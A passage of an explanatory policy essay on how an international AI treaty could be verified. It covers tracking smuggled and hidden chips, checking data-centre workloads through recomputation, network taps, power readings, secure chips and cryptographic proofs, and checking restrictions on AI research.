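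Smuggled chips probably account for much of the uncertainty in counting AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and press investigations already document nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of the range.

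The Chinese government may know where these chips are, even though the US government does not. If China joined a treaty, it could order the owners to declare their chips. Owners who expected punishment would have a strong reason to keep them hidden, so the treaty should probably offer an amnesty. The United States would still have to decide whether to believe the total that China reported.

Plan A is more optimistic than these figures might suggest. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project estimates the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips by watching the giant data centres and using the makers' customer records to trace the rest. He attributes the figure to the plan's supplement on covert projects, though the AI Futures Project has not officially endorsed his essay. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, say about 99% of AI-relevant compute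 is in large data centres that states could declare. That does not mean governments would find 99% of it, because a state could fail to declare a data centre or another state could fail to find it.

The 98.5% is compatible with Epoch's 15% because governments have inspectors, subpoenas and spies as well as public documents, but nobody has demonstrated that governments can find that share. Finding 98.5% of today's stock would leave about 300,000 H100-equivalents missing, less than half of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling into China alone. Governments would therefore have to find more than half of those smuggled chips even if they found every other chip in the world. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the scenario's modelling of covert projects a best guess and reports that many team members had different intuitions.

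At a fixed percentage, the number of missing chips would also grow with the total. Plan A assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000, a sixth of that. One project might not be able to gather all the missing chips, but the tracking estimate alone doesn't rule out a much larger project than the one Plan A describes.

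How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on how much compute everyone else is allowed to have. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, where the declared projects have far more compute. It might gain much more if the world had dismantled its chip industry. The participant who favoured dismantling it replied that governments can control physical objects, such as chips and factories, more competently than research. He also thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a project without new supplies would gradually lose its compute. Chip failures might not be enough, though, unless governments also slowed research on algorithms, since better algorithms would let the surviving chips do more.

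### Chips that are hardest to track

Chinese factories could undermine a system that relies on TSMC and ASML. For now, export controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

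China is trying to end this dependence. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of a machine for making the most advanced chips. They completed it in early 2025, and it was still being tested when Reuters reported on it. If it leads to large-scale production, Western sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories, and China would presumably demand the same access in Taiwan and the United States.

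A secret factory is a more remote danger. Koopmanschap and Barten think that plants for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build secretly today and will probably remain so for some years. The Shenzhen prototype alone nearly fills a factory floor. If a party refused to let inspectors track a known factory, the other parties would want production there to stop.

A state could also divide a cluster among many small sites. Thirty-two containers with 100 chips each could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if the chips worked together as efficiently as they would in one building, but so far they can't. The largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The article also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model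 on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organise secretly.

This is more reassuring for Plan A than for MIRI's proposal. If a frontier model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10²⁴, the limit above which MIRI would ban training. A treaty with a cap that low would already have to treat groups of small sites as a danger and count their chips together.

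Customers can rent chips from another country, so even a correctly registered chip may serve someone its owner's government doesn't know about. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have remote access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly half the world's stock. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish the number and apparently don't give it to the US government either. A registry of chip locations would therefore have to be combined with the customer records that the conditional treaty requires of cloud providers. According to ChinaTalk, such records are necessary even to enforce America's existing export rules.

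Military facilities raise the same problems, and they are where governments least want inspectors. The parties could exempt a fixed number of chips for defence, but the number would have to be very small, since 320 chips would be enough to exceed MIRI's cap in 90 days. They could instead let inspectors count the chips at a military site and check their serial numbers without seeing what the chips were running. Satellite images could reveal new construction at the site, and manufacturers' records would show how many chips the defence ministry had bought openly. None of this would reveal chips the ministry had bought through front companies before the treaty began.

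## Checking what the chips are used for

Inspectors can't tell what a site's chips are computing by counting them. Suppose the AISIs have ordered the company that was training M to stop, and state B's inspectors visit its data centre, which holds 100,000 chips. The company tells them most chips now serve customers with an older model and the rest do permitted safety research. The building looks just as it did while M was in training. The inspectors could check the company's claim by reading its code, model weights and users' messages, but state A won't let a rival see them.

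*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem into four checks. Inspectors have to check that the owner did the work it declared, that the rules allow this work, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the owner has no hidden chips. An owner that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden site only 40% of the time, the owner would build a hidden site, and the treaty's chance of catching it would be 40%.

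The paper covers only large-scale work, which it defines as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Work on that scale roughly fits a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a few hundred chips would be enough to exceed MIRI's cap.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud customers are the easiest to check, because providers already have to record their use to bill them. Under the conditional treaty's customer checks, each provider could report how many chips each large customer used and for how long, and the government would add up each customer's use across providers. At 40% utilisation, a customer renting 2,000 chips from each of two providers could do 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, although neither provider's chips alone would be enough to reach 10²⁵.

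These reports put an upper limit on what the customer could have trained, but they don't show whether it trained anything, because the provider normally can't see the customer's program. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* suggests that an agreement could compel data centres to produce logs of how customers have used them, but inspectors would still need a way to check that the logs were true.

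Baker and colleagues would also use reporting to decide whom to blame. A provider or host government should notice a local violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report it might suggest complicity. Where a developer owns its data centre, inspectors have to check the computing work directly.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

Training is a long series of calculations that another computer can repeat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a verification scheme based on this. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could train on chips outside the scheme.

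The developer would save a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals during training, together with the code, the order of the training data and the random numbers it used. It would give the inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short string that changes if the record changes but doesn't reveal what the record contains, so the inspectors could tell if the developer changed a record later. The inspectors would then pick a snapshot at random. Their computer would repeat the next stretch of training from that snapshot and compare the result with the developer's next one. The two should match closely but not exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them.

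The inspectors must sample from all the time the chips were available, including time the developer has no record of. Otherwise the developer could keep perfect records of its permitted work and no records of its work on M.

Suppose inspectors divide the site's working time into equal segments and choose k of them at random. If a fraction f of the segments contains undeclared work, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Finishing M would take 10²⁶ of the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the site can do in 90 days, so f would be about 32%, and eight segments would give the inspectors a 95% chance of catching the company. For the same chance of catching a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need about 92 segments, and for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 930. If each segment is 1,000 chips working for an hour, 92 segments are only 0.04% of the site's work, and inspectors with 1,000 chips of their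 own could repeat them in four days.

The formula assumes that the inspectors choose segments at random after the owner has handed over its hashes, that each choice is independent of the others, and that a check always detects undeclared work. If checks detected it only half the time, the inspectors would need to check about twice as many segments. Honest work might also fail a check. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 92 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 9% of the time, so a single failure proves little. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then run a focused investigation and, if they still have doubts, demand a temporary pause of the cluster.

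A developer might also fabricate records of training it never did, to account for time its chips spent on something else. Researchers have proposed extra tests for this, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

Inspectors can check inference in a similar way, which matters because inference may be most of the work a data centre declares during a pause. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the checker runs the declared model on the same input with the same random numbers and measures how far the provider's answer departs from the expected one. The aim is to tell whether any differences are harmless rounding or the provider departed from the declared model and settings, for example by running different weights. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot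 that combines this method with network monitoring on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

### Comparing evidence without giving it away

Someone has to run these checks on the developer's real code, weights and data. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small facility that both sides secure. The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so it knows that nobody has rigged the test. The inspected side controls the space around the chips, so it can block radio signals, search people as they leave and let out only an agreed amount of information, ideally just a pass or a fail.

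A dishonest inspector who could take away only pass-or-fail results would get almost nothing of the model itself. Each result is one bit, so a thousand of them fit into 125 bytes, while the weights of a model with 10¹² parameters take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. But even a few bits can reveal something important, depending on the test, so the owner would want to approve the tests in advance, which would also let the owner prepare for them.

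The trusted cluster could be inside the data centre or elsewhere, perhaps in a neutral country. A separate building is easier for both sides to guard, but the developer would have to send its most valuable data there.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, says an ideal scheme would show one state that another is following the rules while keeping both states' most important secrets secure. A Lawfare essay that builds on the report concludes that verification is possible but not trivial.

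War on the Rocks is more doubtful that states can have both assurance and secrecy, because stronger checks may expose something valuable and limiting that exposure leaves some uncertainty. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections mattered, but inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Negotiators of an AI treaty might have much the same argument about k.

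### Monitoring the cables and the power supply

Recomputation is more convincing if devices outside the owner's control have recorded what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes placing network taps, devices that read the traffic on a cable, on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic. The hashes and the underlying data later go to a secure cluster that the inspectors trust, but the inspectors never see the data directly. If the company claims that a message was an answer from its older model, the cluster can run that model and check.

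Taps at the edge of a data centre can't directly prevent secret training inside it, though they make it harder to get the finished model out. They also offer less assurance about incoming requests than about answers, since people can type anything into a model. Taps between the chips could capture some of the numbers the chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues would record a random sample of this traffic. They think engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but that the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

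Power use also rises and falls regularly during a large training run, because thousands of chips calculate, exchange results, update the weights and start again together. During inference, power use depends on when requests arrive, so it is usually less regular.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single H200 chip. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their program told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The moment when a chip updates a model's weights was especially easy to recognise. A real cheat would try to disguise it, so they made another 680 recordings using four kinds of disguise, but the 97% figure doesn't cover those recordings.

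Even 97% accuracy would not be enough for a treaty if inspectors relied on the program alone. If it mistook 3% of recordings of permitted work for training, one recording from each of 100,000 chips doing permitted work would cause 3,000 false alarms. Longer recordings would help if the errors were random, but permitted work that resembles training might cause a false alarm every time.

Other researchers are trying to do this for larger sites or with less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to pick out the rhythm of one large training run from a whole building's power use, with data from a mathematical model rather than a real site. It also estimates what hiding the rhythm would cost the operator. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200 at Amodo to check a chip's current against the work its owner has declared.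 *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings reported by the chip itself. Its test set includes 93 training programs, 59 of which are disguised as something else. This method doesn't slow the chip down, but inspectors have to trust the chip's readings.

These methods identify the kind of work being done, but that doesn't always show whether the treaty permits it. If a site is only allowed to run existing models, as many would be under MIRI's draft, any large training run there is a violation. Under the conditional treaty, other training continues while M is on hold, and the power use from training M would look much like that from training a permitted model of the same size. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of the training time producing answers, as it does in inference.

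Baker and colleagues therefore combine power readings with recomputation. The inspectors first check that the declared work is genuine, then estimate how much time and power it should have taken. If the chips took longer or used more power, they may have been doing something else as well. This method depends on an accurate estimate. If the estimate is off by 5%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so the inspectors would notice M but might miss a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

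### Security features in the chips

The most complete record of a chip's work would come from the chip itself. In 2020, OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development*, a summary of a report by many researchers, called for secure AI hardware and precise measurement of compute. Two of the features needed for such a record are now on the market, at least in early versions. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a log and sign it with a secret key. Confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on their data without showing the data to one another. With both features, a chip could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data.

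Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test a model in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software for protected areas of AI chips that would give only yes or no answers to questions such as whether a chip is training a model, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

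Chips could also block forbidden work. Astral Codex Ten explains that under Plan A, chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time. If chips needed regular permission to run, a hidden data centre would soon become useless, easing the hardest part of the search for chips. But each government could also shut down the other's AI industry. One proposed safeguard would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Beijing might still reject the system because it is sceptical of Western verification technology. Free Times links this scepticism to a 2025 dispute in which Nvidia drew criticism after US lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely.

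A determined state would also have the chips for years and could attack them physically. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing today's stock of about 20 million would cost $600 billion.

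Separate devices such as taps and power sensors avoid some of these problems, because engineers can keep them simple and choose security over speed. States would still worry that the other side had hidden a spying function in them. Baker and colleagues suggest using the same published design everywhere and letting each side take a random sample apart.

Cryptography could replace some of the trust in hardware. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a system that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model, and anyone can then check a proof against it without seeing the weights. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors.

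In Anthropic's tests, making a proof took about 72 times as much work per GPU as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Proving every answer would require about 72 extra chips for each chip serving customers. Proving a random 0.1% of answers would require only about 7% more chips. The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove.

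FlashProve also requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from ordinary inference fully matched that version's first choices, so providers might have to change how they run their models. A proof that the approved model gave an answer also doesn't show what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

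### Making data centres worse at training

Inspectors would have less to check if a data centre could hardly train a large model. Training on many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data at every step, but separate groups of chips can run a trained model for customers with little data passing between groups. A treaty could therefore allow fast connections within small groups of chips but only slow ones between groups.

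If the groups have to exchange 2 terabytes at each of 100,000 training steps, the exchanges take about six days in total at 400 gigabytes a second, but more than six years at one gigabyte a second. Inspectors could check the limit by examining cables and switches, which reveals far less than reading code would. But developers would look for training methods that need less communication, so the limit might have to become stricter over time. The limit would also hinder permitted training, and inference with models too large for one group.

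In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed going further. Nautilus interviewed two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These restrict certain operations that training requires, so even a large number would be of little practical use for training. Manufacturers could also set them up to run only approved models.

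With such chips, nobody would have to infer from a new data centre's power use whether it was training a model. The roughly 20 million chips already sold would still need other checks until they wore out or their owners gave them up. The proposal also suits an immediate halt better than a conditional treaty, because developers would need chips for training until the trigger was met, and switching to new chips after that would take years.

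### How soon the checks could work

The table shows how far each method had come by late 2026 and what it would mainly cost.

| Method | State of development | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer checks | Could start with existing billing records | Paperwork and some loss of customers' privacy |
| Recomputation | Pilot on a rack of H200s | A trusted cluster and detailed records |
| Network taps | Designs and the same pilot | A device on every monitored link |
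| Power sensors | Tests on single chips, models of whole sites | Sensors, and time spent on false alarms |
| Secure chips | On sale, but probably not safe from a determined state | Up to $120 billion for every 4 million chips replaced |
| Cryptographic proof | Research prototype for inference | About 72 times the GPU work for each answer proved |
| Inference-only chips | Proposal | New chip designs and an end to flexible use |

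Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of chips by a few percent. That may be right if manufacturers build the required features into future chips, but not if governments have to replace chips already in use.

External devices could arrive sooner than a new generation of chips. First, engineers would have to finish designing the devices, both sides would have to inspect the designs and a factory would have to make the devices. If a rack holds 72 chips, 20 million chips fill about 280,000 racks, and crews that equipped 1,000 racks a day would finish in about nine months. Waiting for owners to replace their old chips would take about five years, if most chips last that long.

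Human sources need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, in addition to chip security, network taps and power sensors. Each layer could in principle reveal a violation that the others had missed, but how well the human layers work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. AI Frontiers is more confident, arguing that inspectors with digital records and physical access could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for M, which would occupy almost a third of a huge site for three months, but much less so for a run that takes 0.3% of the site.

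David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools were ready. He says he is not an expert, but his view fits the RAND paper's conclusion that owners could probably get around the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. Inspectors can easily check that a data centre is switched off, because it then draws hardly any power. But shutting data centres down would also end the services they already provide, so a pause that started before the tools were ready would be far more disruptive than one that started after.

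Money for this research may be easier to get than agreement on a treaty. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for the government to accelerate verification technology, even though they aren't sure a slowdown would be worthwhile. Lucid has set up racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too, which should make its results more credible than a developer's own demonstration.

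Amodo also wants governments and companies to decide which claims they most need to verify, because some tools can support only one. A halt to all training could rely largely on tools that show a site is doing only inference. The conditional treaty would also need tools that check training against agreed code and data, because a detector that only recognises training could not distinguish M from a model whose training the AISIs had allowed to continue.

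## Checking restrictions on research

Even if inspectors could check every large training run, researchers could keep finding ways to train a model like M with fewer chips. Any fixed compute limit therefore weakens over time. For this reason, MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as training. The conditional treaty would not restrict research, but it lets the AISIs lower the threshold as methods improve.

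### How quickly a compute limit weakens

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, triples every year, as MIRI assumes in its draft. If the limit on training runs is 10²⁵ FLOP, a run at that limit would achieve after two years what took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, states would have to cut the limit to a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, they would have to divide the original limit by gᵗ after t years.

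Several recent estimates of g are much higher than three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of two to 200.

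The table shows how much each rate would weaken a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. The last column gives the number of H100s that could reach the reduced limit in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly gain | Source | What 10²⁵ FLOP could match after two years | Limit that holds capability constant | Chips to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | MIRI's draft | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
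| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 10²³ | 32 |
| 20× | MIRI's later forecast | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²² | 8 |

Eight chips are half the number MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Under the conditional treaty, a lower threshold would also give the AISIs more models to test.

Capping compute without restricting research would slow AI progress but not stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models have gained about 0.55 points a year on their capability scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Part of this gain comes from training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If training compute were held fixed, better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year, though the estimate ranges from 0.1 to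 0.5.

### Why the estimates differ

Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency directly. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, then fitted the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its methods. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their averages, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the factor is about six.

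Estimating k required groups of models that differed in compute but not in methods. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series. The estimate was a factor of four per year using the Llama 2 models and 20 using the Llama 3.1 models. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes this estimate a lot.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's forecast of 20 is for matching a capability that another model has already reached. A developer can do this with little compute by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. Researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. This catch-up rate is the right one for a cheat who wants to copy a known dangerous model. It is less useful for estimating how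 fast anyone could go beyond the best existing model, which distillation alone doesn't make possible.

Some methods also work better in larger training runs. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. For runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. If this pattern holds, a cap would slow efficiency gains by keeping training runs too small to benefit from some new methods. But the researchers tested nothing above 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ is higher still, so developers working at the cap would already have most of the gains from scale that the researchers describe.

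A cap on compute would not prevent much of the research either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in 28 hours.

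Barnett didn't count failed experiments or later, larger tests, so the researchers used more compute than this. Compute requirements are also rising, and on current trends a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s by 2028. However, researchers who were short of compute would presumably learn to use less of it.

### What states would restrict

Under MIRI's draft, states would monitor "controlled" research and prohibit "banned" research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general AI, methods for training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each party, would set the boundary between the two categories and revise it as technology changed. States would also have to refrain from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research, so they couldn't evade the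 ban by dividing a project between countries.

The draft paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) proposes 28 methods that states could use to check compliance, but leaves open exactly what to ban. The methods are aimed at three kinds of violator: secret state projects, well-known AI companies, and academics or small groups working on their own. Inspectors would work for a technical body that some of the member states might staff. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and a researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct.

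Inspectors can look for the chips that experiments require, but small experiments may use too few to be found. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a project trying to advance the frontier of AI would need more chips and be easier to notice. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow such a project.

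The small number of leading experts would help inspectors. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of the 5,000, but not of everyone who could run an experiment.

Automating research would make restrictions easier to check in one respect, because people would object less to constant monitoring of AI systems than of scientists. But anyone can copy an AI system, and a copy is much harder to find than a person, especially if it runs on a home computer.

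Scher expects the law itself to deter most people. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 10% would reduce a yearly gain of 3× to 3^0.1, or about 1.12×. After two years, a fixed limit would then be about 25% too high instead of nine times too high. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because researchers who broke the law would concentrate on the most promising ideas, but a ban could still be worthwhile without catching everyone.

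### Finding secret projects

Scher ranks his methods by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks. For detecting secret projects, he ranks whistleblowers first. States would give them secure ways to report, pay them rewards, and offer them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

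Intelligence agencies would also watch the communications, hiring and chip rentals of organisations likely to break the rules. A separate search for unknown projects would use informants, intercepted messages and published research. Scher thinks this would be harder than past searches for secret weapons programmes, because AI research leaves few physical traces apart from its chips.

Inspectors could interview researchers and officials. If they suspected a violation, an international judge could issue a warrant to search buildings, files and computers. Researchers tend to record their experiments, so a search might find written evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a state request a short-notice inspection that the inspected state has no right to refuse, although no state has ever requested one.

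The remaining methods rank lower. Leaders would declare that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. Investigators would use lie detectors, and undercover agents would pose as recruiters for illegal projects. Lie detector tests would wrongly flag many innocent people. If 20 of 10,000 researchers were cheating, a test that caught 80% of cheats and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would flag 16 cheats and about 1,000 innocent researchers. Scher would use lie detector results only to prompt further investigation.

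### Monitoring known organisations

Companies such as OpenAI could keep offering their existing models but would have to accept monitoring. The table lists Scher's methods for monitoring them, in his order of priority.

| Method | How it would work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | An AI screens all code and reports suspected violations | Inspectors need proof that it checked everything and that nobody fooled it |
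| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full-time inside the organisation | Companies may find this harder to accept than keeping records |
| Monitoring software | Programs record activity on work devices | Staff could use other devices |
| Checks on chip design tools | Suppliers restrict their design software to permitted work | Useful only if the treaty restricts chip research |
| Checks on chip factories | Inspectors look for banned improvements in new chips | Useful only if the treaty restricts chip research |
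| Joint statements | Employees from several divisions certify that no banned work is under way | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Registration of plans | Researchers submit projects before starting | It is hard to predict where research will lead |
| Review before publication | Researchers submit results before releasing them | Researchers would have to stop sharing unfinished work in public |
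| Education | Officials explain the rules and how to report violations | Prevents some violations but detects none |
| Records on request | The organisation keeps notes, code changes and chip logs for inspectors | Weaker evidence than resident auditors could gather |
| Model evaluations | Outside testers look for unexplained gains in capability | Results can only justify further investigation |
| Controlled workplaces | Staff work in secure rooms without personal devices | Very intrusive |

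### Checking chips and keeping tools from spreading

Inspectors could also look for banned research when they check data-centre workloads. Scher suggests that they start by reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for methods that nobody knew before the ban. Researchers on a secret project might invent such a method on eight chips, but they would want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors should already be monitoring most large clusters.

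Software could also read users' requests and models' answers for signs of banned research. Other checks would search training data for prohibited improvements, such as too much AI-generated text, and use power and memory readings to spot experiments. Chips could block any model that isn't on an approved list. Scher notes that similar locks on digital media have a poor record.

Three further measures would keep dangerous tools from violators. States would stop developers from training AI that can do AI research, perhaps by limiting programming code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on research tests. They would secure the weights of any such AI that already existed. They would also protect unpublished algorithms and data, although algorithmic secrets are often small and easy to pass on.

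Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects, and automated reviews of code and inference the best ways to monitor known organisations. He also thinks reviewing training runs is especially valuable. States could easily start whistleblower programmes and interviews, but most of the chip checks need much more research. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

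### Separating safety research from capability research

A pause should give researchers time to make AI safe, but safety research can also make AI more capable. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, to make models refuse dangerous requests. The method also makes models more useful, and Barnett counts it as a source of algorithmic progress. Filtering training data can remove dangerous material and also reduce the compute a developer needs.

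A researcher's intentions therefore don't determine whether a project is safe to allow. MIRI's draft bases its restrictions on effects, and covers training methods that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required. Scher acknowledges that such effects are hard to predict. Under the draft, researchers could ask the classifying division for a ruling, and the division could change its rules as it learned more.

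MIRI hopes the restrictions would do negligible harm outside AI but accepts that they may have to be fairly broad within it. That would be a serious drawback if they slowed alignment research, which has to succeed before a halt can safely end. States could allow ambiguous safety work in supervised laboratories and review the results before publication. But neither MIRI nor Scher offers a test that two rival governments could apply to the same experiment and expect to reach the same verdict.

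### Academic freedom and privacy

A research ban could also fail in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the US First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too. Using secrecy rules to stop publication would be a "classic prior restraint", which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

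The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

A conditional treaty might have an advantage here, because a finding that a particular model was dangerous would give a court better evidence of an immediate threat than a forecast could. But research published before the finding would remain public.

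Scher warns that governments could misuse his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He wants automated checks to protect privacy by default and involve a human reviewer only when necessary. He also points out that some methods, such as whistleblower programmes, intrude very little. MIRI suggests incentives as well as penalties, citing a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

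These proposals would reduce the intrusion, but they wouldn't stop a government from using its list of AI researchers to pursue critics. The penalties could also be severe. MIRI leaves each state to set them, but suggests in a footnote exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence at humanity's expense could count as a crime against humanity.

### When AI does the research

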